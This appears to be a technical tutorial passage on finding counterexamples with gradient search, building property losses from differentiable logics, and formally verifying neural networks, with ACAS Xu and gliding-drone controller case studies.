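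Both papers by Flinkow and colleagues use AutoPGD, a version of PGD by Croce and Hein that adjusts its step length automatically. It starts with long steps. At set intervals, if too few steps have raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step length and continues from the best point so far. Flinkow and colleagues chose AutoPGD because the success of standard PGD depends strongly on its settings. The 2025 framework modifies AutoPGD, and its search accepts arbitrary boxes. AutoPGD corrects a bad step length but still climbs to the nearest local maximum, so it also needs restarts.

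Most attack software takes an ε-ball and a label as input. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF, a tool that converts a property over an input region into an equivalent set of local robustness problems. PGD and other standard attacks can then search for violations. If the region is a box, one can do the conversion by rescaling the box to a cube and adding output layers that return one class where the postcondition holds and another where it fails. The conversion doesn't make the search easier, because the resulting ball still covers the whole region. In that study, the attack searches a network trained on data from the physical system, so a violation in the network still needs to be tested on the system itself.

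### Losses that keep a gradient

If the search maximises a *DL2* loss, a starting point with a margin of −0.3 doesn't move, because the loss and its gradient are both zero there. With 80 starts of 50 steps, such a search might test only 80 random points. Flinkow and colleagues report the same problem with the fuzzy logics, including product logic.

A signed loss avoids this problem because, like the margin, it is negative where the postcondition holds and rises towards zero as the input approaches a violation. Quantitative linear logic produces losses of this kind, as does a measure for signal temporal logic (STL), which was originally meant for signals that change over time.

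Minimising the loss of the negated postcondition, as the adversary in *DL2* does, also avoids the problem. For property 2, the negation requires clear of conflict to score at least as high as every turn. Its loss in *DL2* is the sum of four terms of the form

max(0, score of the turn − score of clear of conflict)

This sum has a gradient as long as any turn scores higher than "clear of conflict", and every such turn contributes to the gradient, not just the highest-scoring one. The sum becomes flat once the search finds a violation, so it can't guide the search to the worst violation. A search can use the sum until it finds a violation and then switch to the margin.

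Flinkow and colleagues compared the losses on handwritten digits, requiring the score of the correct class to exceed a threshold. Because this property contains no "and" or "or", the losses differ mainly in whether they stop at zero. Marabou proved the property for 24.2% of test cases after training with *DL2* and for 93.4% after training with either signed loss. Better searching may not explain all of this difference. A signed loss also continues to push the weights after the score has passed the threshold, which leaves a margin that *DL2* does not create.

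### Sampling and splitting the box

With five inputs, an engineer can test a grid of points across the region. A grid with 20 values per input has 3.2 million points, which would take around 15 minutes to test at the sampling search's rate on N<sub>1,6</sub> of about 3,700 samples per second. The repair study evaluated each repaired ACAS Xu network on a grid of more than 24 million points. Grids become impossible with many more inputs. For a digit image with 784 pixels, even two values per pixel would give 2<sup>784</sup> combinations.

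The grid should cover only the precondition region. If the grid of 24 million points had 30 evenly spaced values per input, only about 11,000 of its points would lie in property 2's box. A regular grid can also miss a narrow pocket of violations between its points. Random points have no systematic gaps, but they leave some areas empty by chance. A Sobol sequence is a compromise, a fixed list of points that fills a box more evenly than random points do.

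Published comparisons can make gradients look more useful than they are. For the drone rule about pitching down far above the line, the percentages reported by Flinkow and colleagues are consistent with 64 test points. In the network trained only on data, random sampling found violations for two of these points and gradient search for 42. But the random sampling, which is used to measure constraint accuracy (CAcc), tried only one input per test point, whereas the gradient search could try 4,000. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of network evaluations.

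The two methods also work well together. One can sample 10,000 points, which takes little time in a small network, and start PGD from the ten with the highest margins. Sampling locates promising areas, where PGD can then find violating regions too small for sampling to hit.

Splitting the box into smaller boxes and starting a search in each one spreads the starting points evenly across the region. Property 2's box is already narrow in distance and both speeds, so only the two angles need to be cut. Cutting each angle into ten parts gives 100 smaller boxes whose sides are all between 0.05 and 0.1. With 100 random starting points instead, about 37 of these boxes would have none. Like a grid, splitting becomes impractical with many inputs, because cutting each of n inputs in half produces 2<sup>n</sup> boxes.

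### Using a solver or a verifier

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at the current point. L-BFGS-B, a standard optimisation method for problems with bounds, also uses earlier gradients to estimate how the slope changes, and it uses that estimate to choose the direction and length of its steps. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 verification competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, draws points from a Sobol sequence and refines the most extreme ones with L-BFGS-B. It came last of seven tools, but it entered only nine of the 25 benchmarks, so its rank is weak evidence of the quality of its search.

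On ACAS Xu, where PGD with ten starts had failed, the repair study had more success with SpecAttack, the search that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues developed for repair. SpecAttack combines global optimisation with a local gradient-based method. It was about ten times as fast as the verifier on these networks, but had no significant speed advantage on handwritten digits. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs and only moderately with the size of the network, so it suits controllers better than image classifiers.

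Mixed-integer linear programming can find the exact maximum. It describes the network by linear constraints, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit receives the weighted sum a, which always lies between A < 0 and B > 0. Its output z then satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ B · d, z ≤ a − A · (1 − d)

where d is 0 or 1. If d = 1, these constraints force z = a, and if d = 0, they force z = 0. For property 2, a further variable t must be at least as large as each turn's score, and the solver maximises the clear-of-conflict score minus t. The result is the highest margin in the box, up to rounding. As in Reluplex, the difficulty is the number of combinations, since each unit may need its own variable d.

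Branch and bound, which many verifiers use, also covers the whole box. The verifier computes an upper limit on the margin over the box. If the limit is negative, the box contains no violation and the verifier discards it. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, where the limits are usually tighter. For example, if the margin is −0.3 at the centre of a box and cannot change by more than 0.2 within it, the verifier can discard the box without testing another point. PGD cannot rule out part of a region this way.

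According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT can split the input box, and PyRAT does so for smaller networks and problems. The α,β-CROWN team reports that a new method for discarding parts of the region more than halved the running time for one type of control problem.

A verifier can stop at the first counterexample or keep searching for the worst one. The repair study tried both on the 34 networks that fail property 2, with a limit of three hours per network. All 34 repairs finished when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, but only 28 did when it had to find the worst.

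Even a fast verifier is too slow to replace PGD at every training step. In Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments, training took about three days and 17 hours, including all the gradient searches. Verifying the finished networks took eight days and 19 hours, although the verifier checked only a sample of the test cases, with a 30-second limit on each. A practical approach is to use PGD and sampling during training and call the verifier occasionally, when they no longer find violations.

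### When the search finds nothing

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. The 2025 competition used standard software to recompute the outputs for each submitted input. A search that finds no counterexample produces no comparable evidence that others can check.

A search that finds no violation still supports a statistical statement. If 10,000 independent random points from the region contain no violation, then with 95% confidence, less than 0.03% of the region violates the property. If 80 PGD searches from independent random starts all fail, then with the same confidence, less than 3.7% of starting points would lead that search to a violation. Neither statement rules out a violation somewhere in the region, and the second applies only to the steps, loss and network used.

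If PGD searches poorly, its failure to find a violation is weak evidence that the region contains none. In the digit experiment, AutoPGD found no violations in the networks trained with *DL2*, but Marabou found counterexamples in about 47% of the cases it checked. Flat gradients may have contributed to AutoPGD's failure if the attack used the same *DL2* loss as the training.

Training can also make PGD worse at finding violations. It can lower the loss at the points PGD finds either by removing violations or by changing the loss gradients so that PGD no longer reaches them. A final test should therefore use a different search from the one in training, with more starting points and a different loss function.

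The search also needs a test on a network known to violate the property. For property 2, N<sub>2,7</sub> is a good choice because 200 random points almost always include a violation. If PGD finds none there, the likely causes are a wrong sign in the loss, bounds in the wrong units, a bad step length or a flat gradient. N<sub>1,6</sub> is a harder test because its violations took tens of thousands of samples to find.

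SobolBox may report that a property holds when its search finds no violation, although its developer acknowledges that this answer is unsound. The 2025 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer, deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and gave zero for "unknown". Reporting "holds" after finding no violation therefore has a higher expected score than reporting "unknown" only if the answer is right more than 15 times out of 16.

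## Turning the postcondition into a loss and training on it

Training on a counterexample requires a property loss, which grows as the output moves further from satisfying the postcondition Q. Its gradient gives the direction in which to correct the output. The loss excludes the precondition because including it would weaken the correction of violations near the edge of the input region.

### From a formula to a number

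*DL2* gives the comparison t ≤ t′ the loss max(t − t′, 0), adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or", so the loss of a formula is zero exactly when the formula holds. The loss of a comparison is a hinge, which stays at zero while the comparison holds and then rises in proportion to the gap. For a strict comparison t < t′, Fischer and colleagues add a constant if the two sides are equal. *DL2* removes "not" by moving it inwards until it reaches a comparison and then negating that comparison, so "not t ≤ t′" becomes t′ < t.

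A table of differentiable logics in the 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues appears to swap two of these rules, giving the product for "and" and the sum for "or". Anyone who copied the table would train for a different property. For ACAS Xu property 2, the sum of the four hinges is zero only if all four turns score at least as high as "clear of conflict". The network would therefore learn to advise "clear of conflict" throughout the region.

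The framework's software probably implements the rules correctly. One of its experiments requires a network's output to be above 0.184 and below 0.19, which is two comparisons joined by "and". If the software multiplied the two hinges, the loss would always be zero, because no output is both too low and too high, and training on it would have no effect. Yet training with *DL2* raised constraint security for this requirement from 0% to 95.31%. The 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues also gives the rules correctly.

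A guarantee about a loss of exactly zero is of limited use in training. Training evaluates the loss only at inputs that the search has found, so a loss of zero there doesn't prove that the property holds in the rest of the region. The guarantee also doesn't show that a network with a loss of 0.01 is closer to satisfying the property than one with 0.02. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that such a guarantee is of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. That is too strong for a single input, where a hinge loss reaches zero as soon as the comparison holds.

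### One violation under different rules

Property 2 requires at least one turn to score higher than "clear of conflict" (COC):

(COC < weak left) or (COC < weak right) or (COC < strong left) or (COC < strong right)

Suppose the network gives COC a score of 1.0 and the four turns 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The output violates the property because COC has the highest score. The network advises a strong right turn, which has the lowest score. The four hinges are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table shows the loss under four rules for "or" and its gradient with respect to each score. Training lowers scores with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative one.

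| Rule for "or" | Loss | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (*DL2*) | 0.0024 | 0.05 | −0.024 | −0.012 | −0.008 | −0.006 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft minimum, p = 5 | −0.057 | 1 | −0.455 | −0.276 | −0.167 | −0.102 |
| Capped sum (Łukasiewicz) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product's gradient with respect to the COC score is only a twentieth of the minimum's, and this ratio depends on the size of the gaps. If all four hinges were 0.01, the product's gradient would be 0.000004, so training would hardly correct a violation in which the five scores are almost tied. If the scores in the example were expressed in units a hundredth as large, the product's gradient would be 50,000.

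The minimum of the four gaps is the margin that the search maximises. Its gradient does not depend on the units, but it acts only on COC and the turn closest to beating it. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who adapted signal temporal logic (STL) for learning, consider this a defect. They want a rule to be "shadow-lifting", so that an improvement in any part improves the whole. They proved that no rule for combining two numbers can be shadow-lifting, associative (the grouping of the parts makes no difference) and idempotent ("A or A" has the same value as A) at once. The minimum is not shadow-lifting, and their own rule for STL is not associative. The product is not idempotent, so writing a comparison with a loss of 0.1 twice reduces the loss to 0.01.

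For property 2, it's not obvious that every part should receive a gradient. The product and the soft minimum also raise the score of strong right, the network's current advice. Raising it enough would make the network advise something else, which property 2 does not require. The minimum corrects the ranking with less interference, but it can switch back and forth between two turns with similar scores.

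Fuzzy logics use truth values from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and training minimises the distance from 1. To compare them with the other rules, suppose that a comparison's truth value is 1 minus the amount it missed by, so a miss of 0.1 gives 0.9. Gödel logic takes the largest truth value for "or", which gives the same loss as the minimum. Product logic combines two values as x + y − xy. Combining all four values this way gives 0.9976, so the loss is 0.0024, the same as in *DL2*. Łukasiewicz logic adds the values and caps the result at 1. The four values add up to 3, so the formula counts as completely true, the loss is 0, and training does not correct the violation.

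"And" in Łukasiewicz logic has a similar flat area, because it computes x + y − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with an older system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, and the requirement that two variables both equal 1. If both start at 0.2, the gradient is zero, so the optimiser cannot change them. *DL2* uses the loss |x − 1| + |y − 1|, and minimising it moves both variables towards 1.

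### The soft minimum and its margin

The soft minimum comes from Quantitative Linear Logic, which Flinkow and colleagues tested in 2026. For n parts with the values a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub>, it is

−(1/p) · log(e<sup>−p·a<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>−p·a<sub>n</sub></sup>)

where p controls how closely it follows the true minimum. The values are signed differences, such as the COC score minus a turn's score, so a negative value means that the comparison holds.

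In the example, the soft minimum is about −0.057. A negative loss should mean that the property holds, but here the property fails. The loss is negative because the soft minimum in effect adds up four near misses.

The size of this error has a limit. Let a be the smallest of the n values. The sum of exponentials includes e<sup>−p·a</sup>, and none of its n terms is larger, so the sum lies between e<sup>−p·a</sup> and n times that. It follows that

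a − log(n)/p ≤ soft minimum ≤ a

The error is largest when all the parts are equal. Flinkow and colleagues state this for two parts, where the largest error is log(2)/p. They also prove that the sign of the loss matches the truth of the formula only when p is infinite.

Adding log(n)/p to the loss corrects the error, because the result is never below the true minimum. With four parts and p = 5, this adds 0.277, and the loss in the example becomes 0.220. However, the corrected loss can be positive even when the property holds. For example, if one turn beats COC by 0.2 and the other three fall short by 1, property 2 holds, but the corrected loss is 0.076.

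A larger p also reduces the error, without a margin. In the example, the loss becomes positive once p exceeds about 6.6. At p = 50, the loss is 0.0999, and the margin would be only 0.028. But more than 99% of the gradient on the turn scores then goes to weak left, so training is almost the same as with the ordinary minimum.

Adding a constant margin to the loss doesn't change any gradients, so the margin alone doesn't affect the direction of training or of the search. It matters where a program compares the loss with zero, for instance to stop a search at the first counterexample or to skip inputs that already satisfy the property, but evaluating the original comparisons is simpler for these decisions. The margin also matters if the soft "or" is part of a larger formula, because the other soft rules weight each part by its value. "And" needs no margin because its soft maximum is never below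 the true maximum, so it can only err towards reporting a violation.

Capucci and colleagues prove that, for formulas without "for all" or "there exists", e<sup>−loss</sup> equals the degree to which the formula holds in their logic. In the example this degree is 1.06. One of their methods for converting degrees to true or false counts any degree of 1 or more as true, so it would accept the property even though it is violated. Their theorem gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, but at finite p the value describes the softened formula, not the original.

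### The training step

With a property loss L<sub>Q</sub> chosen, training minimises the objective given earlier, which combines the prediction loss L on the data, weighted by λ, with the highest property loss in the precondition region R, weighted by 1 − λ. One update works as follows:

1. Compute the prediction loss and its gradient on a batch of training data.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search R for the input x* with the highest property loss.
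3. Keep x* fixed and compute the gradient of the property loss at x* with respect to the weights.
4. Add the two gradients, each multiplied by its weight, and update the network.

Step 3 treats x* as fixed, although changing the weights also moves the worst input. The gradient is still correct if x* is the true maximum and no other input ties with it, because a small change in the weights then changes the maximum loss and the loss at x* by the same amount, to first order. If the search finds only a local maximum, the gradient is valid for that input but may not be for the worst one.

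If all data points share one region, as in property 2, a batch needs only one search, but it is still sensible to train on several of the worst inputs. Following the gradient at a single input may correct one violation and create another elsewhere, while the average gradient over several inputs from different parts of the region changes less from one update to the next.

The property loss can override the training labels in the region where it applies while barely changing the average prediction loss. If the ACAS Xu data were spread evenly, only one in 5,000 labels would lie in property 2's region, so those labels would have 0.02% of the influence on the prediction loss. The property loss doesn't depend on the number of labels. Overriding the labels is useful if they are wrong, but otherwise it does harm.

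### Balancing the two losses

The two losses can differ greatly in scale. In the drone experiment described below, the network trained only on data has a typical error of 3% of the output range. If the outputs are rescaled to a range of 1, the squared error has a slope of about 0.06 at this error, while a hinge has a slope of 1, which is 17 times as steep. In the original units, the ratio would be nearly 1,400. A fixed λ that works for one property or choice of units may therefore fail for another.

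Flinkow and colleagues set the loss weights with GradNorm, which Chen and colleagues developed for networks that learn several tasks at once. GradNorm measures the length of each loss's weighted gradient and adjusts the weights during training to make these lengths similar. It allows a somewhat longer gradient for a loss that has fallen more slowly relative to its starting value.

That comparison with the starting value is awkward for property losses. A *DL2* loss may start at zero, and a signed loss can change from positive to negative. The 2026 experiments of Flinkow and colleagues use a simpler rule, which gives the prediction loss a weight of 1 and the property loss the weight

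λ = α · ‖∇<sub>θ</sub> L‖ / ‖∇<sub>θ</sub> L<sub>Q</sub>‖

with α = 0.5. The weighted property gradient is then always half as long as the data gradient. This removes differences in overall scale, such as the one between 0.05 and 1 in the example. It does not remove differences between inputs in the same batch. Doubling all four gaps multiplies the gradient of the product by eight but leaves that of the minimum unchanged, so the product still concentrates on the worst violations.

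This rule also limits what property training can do. Even if the two gradients point in opposite directions, half of the data gradient remains. With plain gradient descent and small steps, every update would therefore lower the prediction loss on the batch, and the property would only influence how the update does so. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales the update of each weight separately, so the limit does not apply exactly. If the property gradient is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the program has to leave out the property term.

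Even with balancing, some logics reduce accuracy more than others. In the 2025 experiments, a network had to keep its outputs for handwritten digits from changing by more than 0.05 when any pixel changed by up to 0.3. Constraint security rose from 0.49% to 92.38% with *DL2* and to 92.18% with a fuzzy logic, but accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96% with *DL2* and to 86.27% with the fuzzy logic. These figures come from the best of the last ten epochs, chosen by results on the test set, so they are probably slightly optimistic.

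### Replacing the ACAS Xu data

The developers of ACAS Xu have not published the lookup table or the training data, but the trained networks are available and can supply labels. An engineer can draw random inputs from the physical ranges, run one of the 45 networks on them, and train a new network to reproduce the original's five scores by minimising the squared error.

These surrogate data inherit the original network's violations of property 2. The simplest solution is to discard the labels that break the property. Another is to replace them with the nearest scores that the property allows. In the example with scores from 0.6 to 1.0, this means moving COC and weak left to about 0.95, with weak left slightly higher.

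Uniform sampling also draws very few inputs from the region, only about 20 of 100,000. A test set drawn the same way would give almost no information about how property training changed the network's advice there, so the region needs its own training and test samples. Even with those samples, the test measures agreement with the old network rather than with the lookup table.

Starting from the old network's weights can stop the training. If that network produced all the labels, the prediction loss and its gradient are zero at the start. The 2026 balancing rule then gives the property loss a weight of zero, and the violations remain. Using a fixed weight for the property loss avoids this problem.

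### Training a gliding drone's controller

Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for a gliding drone that resembles the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, *Alsomitra macrocarpa*. Kessler and colleagues had introduced the drone as a verification problem. It has no engine and steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its task is to glide along the line y = −x, descending one metre for every metre it moves forward.

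The controller takes six inputs: the drone's velocities along its own two axes, its pitch rate, its pitch angle, and its horizontal and vertical position. Its single output is the position of the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. Values above 0.187 make the drone pitch down, and values below 0.187 make it pitch up. The network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 ReLU units.

Kessler and colleagues generated the training data with a conventional, hand-tuned feedback controller. They recorded 24 of its actions in each of nine simulated flights, for a total of 216 examples.

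Flinkow and colleagues trained networks for four rules:

- **Far above the line:** if the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, the output is at least 0.187.
- **Close to the line:** if it is within 2 metres of the line and its pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747 radians, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
- **Fast descent:** if it is up to 2 metres above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187.
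- **Smoothness:** near the line, the output differs from the output at a data point by at most 0.3 times the distance between the two inputs.

Substituting a data point's horizontal position for x in the height limits turns these conditions into boxes, as described earlier. For example, "at least 2 metres above the line" is y ≥ 2 − x, which becomes y ≥ −28 for a data point at x = 30.

As printed, this definition lets the horizontal position vary. The box for that data point therefore includes the position x = 5, y = −28, where the drone is 23 metres below the line and should pitch up, not down. In the plane of the two positions, about a third of the box does not meet the original condition, and most of that third lies below the line. Fixing x at the data point's value would avoid the problem, and the software may do so.

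The printed 2025 version of the fast-descent rule contains another error, probably a misprint. It requires the forward velocity to be at most −0.3 metres per second, but that velocity ranges from 0.97 to 3.49, so no input qualifies. Kessler and colleagues put the bound on the other velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04.

In the results table, "Error" is the root mean squared error on the test data as a share of the output range, which is 0.012. CAcc is constraint accuracy, measured on random samples, and CSec is constraint security, measured by gradient search.

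| Rule | Training | Error | CAcc | CSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line | Data only | 3.0% | 96.88% | 34.38% |
| | *DL2* | 5.5% | 100% | 98.44% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 5.7% | 100% | 98.44% |
| Close to the line | Data only | 3.0% | 23.44% | 0% |
| | *DL2* | 8.6% | 100% | 95.31% |
| | Gödel logic | 9.0% | 100% | 82.81% |
| | Yager logic | 9.4% | 100% | 85.94% |
| Fast descent | Data only | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
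| | *DL2* | 10.2% | 100% | 95.31% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 9.7% | 100% | 92.19% |
| Smoothness | Data only | 3.0% | 57.81% | 0% |
| | *DL2* | 15.4% | 100% | 71.88% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 18.0% | 100% | 93.75% |

Property training greatly improves constraint security for every rule, but it always increases the error. For the fast-descent rule with *DL2*, the error rises from 0.00036 to 0.0012. Some of this increase is unavoidable because, according to Kessler and colleagues, the rule describes desirable behaviour that the data do not contain.

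A controller that always outputs 0.187 would satisfy all four rules but never steer. High constraint security is therefore not evidence of good control. Readers also need to consider the error, but it measures only how well the network imitates the recorded actions. Flinkow and colleagues report no flights with the trained controllers.

The CAcc and CSec figures are all multiples of 1/64, up to rounding, which suggests that the evaluation used only 64 test points, about 30% of the 216 recorded examples. If so, *DL2* and fuzzy logic differ by only two test points on the fast-descent rule. The improvements over training on data alone are far too large to be explained by a few test points.

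The experiment also gives little evidence about which rules for "and" and "or" work best. Three of the four postconditions are single comparisons, for which the fuzzy logics are identical. The close-to-the-line rule joins two comparisons with "and", but at least one of them is always completely true, and in that case every fuzzy logic returns the truth value of the other. Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Reichenbach logic therefore all reached 82.81%, and Yager's slightly different result probably comes from rounding or chance. None of the postconditions contains an "or", so the experiment does not test the product, minimum or soft minimum on a disjunction like the one in property 2.

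### Verifying the drone's controller

Kessler and colleagues trained networks to meet the pitch-down rule from 2 metres above the line, but they provably met it only from 27 or 30 metres. These networks, with hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 units, were smaller than those in the 2025 experiment.

This gap arose either because the small networks had not learned the rule or because the gradient search missed their violations. The simplified boxes do not explain it, because every state at least 2 metres above the line lies in the box of any data point further along. A network that met the rule in all the boxes would therefore also meet the original rule.

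The close-to-the-line rule failed at every distance tested. None of the networks in the comparison had been trained to satisfy it, so this failure is not evidence against training with a property loss.

All the networks, even the one trained only on data, satisfied the fast-descent rule at every distance. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 experiment, in which a network trained only on data broke the same rule at every random sample. The difference in network size might explain this, or one of the two studies may have tested the wrong region, such as an empty one. The test for empty regions described earlier would show whether the region in the Vehicle specification is empty.

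Kessler and colleagues also tested robustness in ε-balls around the training points, using the weaker condition mentioned earlier, which limits the change in output to L/ε. They tried several values of L and ε. The table shows the share of points that passed at ε = 0.001, with inputs and distances in normalised units.

| L | Allowed change (L/ε) | Data only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
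| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by ε makes the test easier as the ball shrinks, whereas a limit on the slope would allow less change in a smaller ball. If the output is also normalised to a range of 1, an allowed change of 1 permits any output, so the result in the last row is not evidence of robustness. The printed specification also appears to compare the network's output with the training label rather than the network's output at the centre of the ball. If the study ran that version, the test measured prediction error near the data as well as robustness.

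Kessler and colleagues studied the drone and its controller together using CORA, a program that computes a set containing every state the system can reach. The simulation starts at a forward speed of 1 metre per second and a height between 1.43 and 4.29 metres, with all other values at zero. CORA advances it in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the network outputs a new action every half second. As reported earlier, only the network with adversarial training came within 2 metres of the line from all these heights.

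Kessler and colleagues had to simplify the angle at which air meets the wing to get this result, because CORA could not process the full equations of motion. The computed sets still grew exponentially, so they had to split the range of starting heights into smaller intervals and combine the results. Some runs took more than eight hours. When they also allowed a range of values for a second starting quantity, the sets again grew uncontrollably.

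The flights also start outside the region that the Vehicle rules cover. Those rules apply only to inputs within the range of the training data, where the pitch is always below −0.07 radians, but the simulated drone starts at a pitch of zero. So if the controller acts at the moment of release, even a proof of all the rules would not apply to its first action.

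## Checking whether the trained network satisfies the property

A trained network can be checked in three ways. From weakest to strongest, they are random sampling, which gives constraint accuracy (CAcc), gradient search, which gives constraint security (CSec), and verification, which gives verified satisfaction (CSat). A violation found by any of them shows that the network doesn't satisfy the property, so the quickest check can come first. Similarly, the verifier NNV first tries a fixed number of simulated inputs and then computes increasingly precise bounds on the output, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

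Passing the first two checks suggests only that violations are rare or hard to find, whereas a proof rules them out.

### How far search results exceed proofs

Flinkow and colleagues applied all three checks to the same networks in 2026. Their five constraints included these three:

- **Clothing and footwear:** if a picture shows a piece of clothing, its correct class must score at least as high as every type of footwear, and vice versa.
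- **Digits:** the correct class of a handwritten digit must have the highest score.
- **Dice:** for each pair of opposite faces, the network must predict exactly one as visible.

The networks were small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by two fully connected layers. Marabou checked a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The table gives averages over five random seeds. "Own loss" means that the search used the loss from training, and "QLL loss" means that it used the loss from Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) with softness parameter p = 5. The last column is the remainder, the share of images for which Marabou found a counterexample.

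| Constraint | Training | CSec, own loss | CSec, QLL loss | Proved | Timeout | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | Data only | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 79.2% |
| | *DL2* | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| | QLL | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Digits | *DL2* | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| | Four fuzzy logics | 92.3–94.7% | 0.2–0.3% | 0% | 0.2–0.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
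| | QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Dice | *DL2* | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| | QLL | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% | 5.9% | 79.4% |

Constraint security greatly overstated how well the networks satisfied the constraint. For the DL2 networks on clothing and footwear, it was 99.8%, but Marabou proved the constraint for only 31.0% of the images. For the networks trained with fuzzy logics on digits, it was above 92%, but Marabou proved the constraint for none. Constraint accuracy, measured by random sampling, was even less informative because it was 99.8% or 99.9% on clothing and footwear for every training method, including training on data alone.

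QLL narrowed the gap, with the property proved for 87.2% of clothing and footwear images and 46.0% of digit images. These shares varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 12 and 23 percentage points. The QLL networks were also one or two points less accurate than the DL2 networks on both tasks.

Much of the gap comes from the loss that guided the attack. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same *DL2* networks with the QLL loss, constraint security on clothing and footwear fell from 99.8% to 61.8%. For the fuzzy-logic networks on digits, it fell to almost zero. Constraint security measured with each method's own loss can therefore rank the methods in the opposite order from proofs. On digits, the fuzzy logics rank first by constraint security but last by proofs, and QLL does the reverse. The drone results from 2025 include constraint security but no proofs, so they need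 the same caution.

If the search uses a better loss, the remaining difference may be mostly timeouts. On clothing and footwear, Marabou refuted 32.4% of cases for the DL2 networks, while the search with the QLL loss found violations in 38.2% and may have missed none. On the dice, however, the search found violations in the QLL networks for about half of the images, while Marabou found them for 79.4%. If both tested exactly the same condition, the search missed violations for at least 29% of the images.

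Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) found a similar gap in an earlier paper, *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*. They trained networks of similar size to keep the correct digit's score at 3 or above in ε-balls of radius 0.4. Both *DL2* and fuzzy logic reached 100% constraint security, although the test search used twice as many steps as the training search. Marabou then checked 500 images at several radii, again with 30 seconds for each.

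| Radius | *DL2*: proved | Refuted | Timeout | Fuzzy logic: proved | Refuted | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 498 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 368 | 29 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 157 | 144 | 199 |
| 0.35 | 117 | 228 | 155 | 84 | 225 | 191 |
| 0.4 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 27 | 266 | 207 |

Marabou refuted the property for more than half of the images at the training radius, but proved it for about three quarters at half that radius. In the 2026 experiments, halving the radius similarly raised the proved share from 31.0% to 85.6% for the *DL2* networks on clothing and footwear. These results suggest training on a somewhat larger region than the one that needs a proof. For a large box, the extra space must not include inputs where the postcondition contradicts the data.

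All these experiments used ε-balls around images, so their results may not carry over to large boxes with few input dimensions. A large box is harder to search, but having few input dimensions makes verification easier. The ACAS Xu repair study described earlier is more direct evidence. Its gradient search generally found no counterexamples in 34 networks that all violate property 2, so constraint security would have been close to 100% even though verified satisfaction was zero.

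### How a verifier handles a box

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs at once, and most do so by calculating bounds. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, which receive x and −x. Its output is the sum of the two units, which equals |x|, and the postcondition is that the output is at most 1.5.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Each unit receives a value between −1 and 1 and returns a value between 0 and 1, so the sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property because the calculation does not use the fact that both units depend on the same x and cannot both return 1.

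Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence. If a ReLU unit receives a value a between A < 0 and B > 0, its output z satisfies

αa ≤ z ≤ B(a − A)/(B − A)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. With A = −1 and B = 1, the upper bound is (a + 1)/2. Adding the upper bounds of the two units gives

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the result proves the property. The verifier α,β-CROWN applies such bounds to whole networks and tightens them by adjusting slopes like α with gradient steps. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, and NNV and nnenum use star sets, which are other ways to record how the values in a network depend on one another.

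In larger networks, the errors from each layer accumulate, and the bounds may become too loose to prove the property. The verifier then divides the problem, either by fixing a ReLU unit as active or inactive or by cutting the input box. In the example, fixing the first unit as active means that x is at least 0, so the second unit returns 0 and the output is at most 1. The inactive case is symmetric. Cutting the box at x = 0 gives the same two cases. After either division, even simple interval bounds prove the property.

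Splitting one unit usually fixes the states of others too. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, tighter bounds determined the rest. Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify, because one may have fewer units whose state is fixed over the region. One benchmark in the 2025 competition contains networks rewritten to have fewer such units, which makes verification harder but leaves the outputs unchanged.

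The disjunction in ACAS Xu property 2 can require additional splits. A weak left turn may score higher than clear of conflict in one part of the box, while only a strong right turn does in another. No single comparison then holds throughout the box, even with exact bounds. A verifier that bounds each comparison separately has to split the box until each piece has at least one turn that scores higher than clear of conflict everywhere in that piece.

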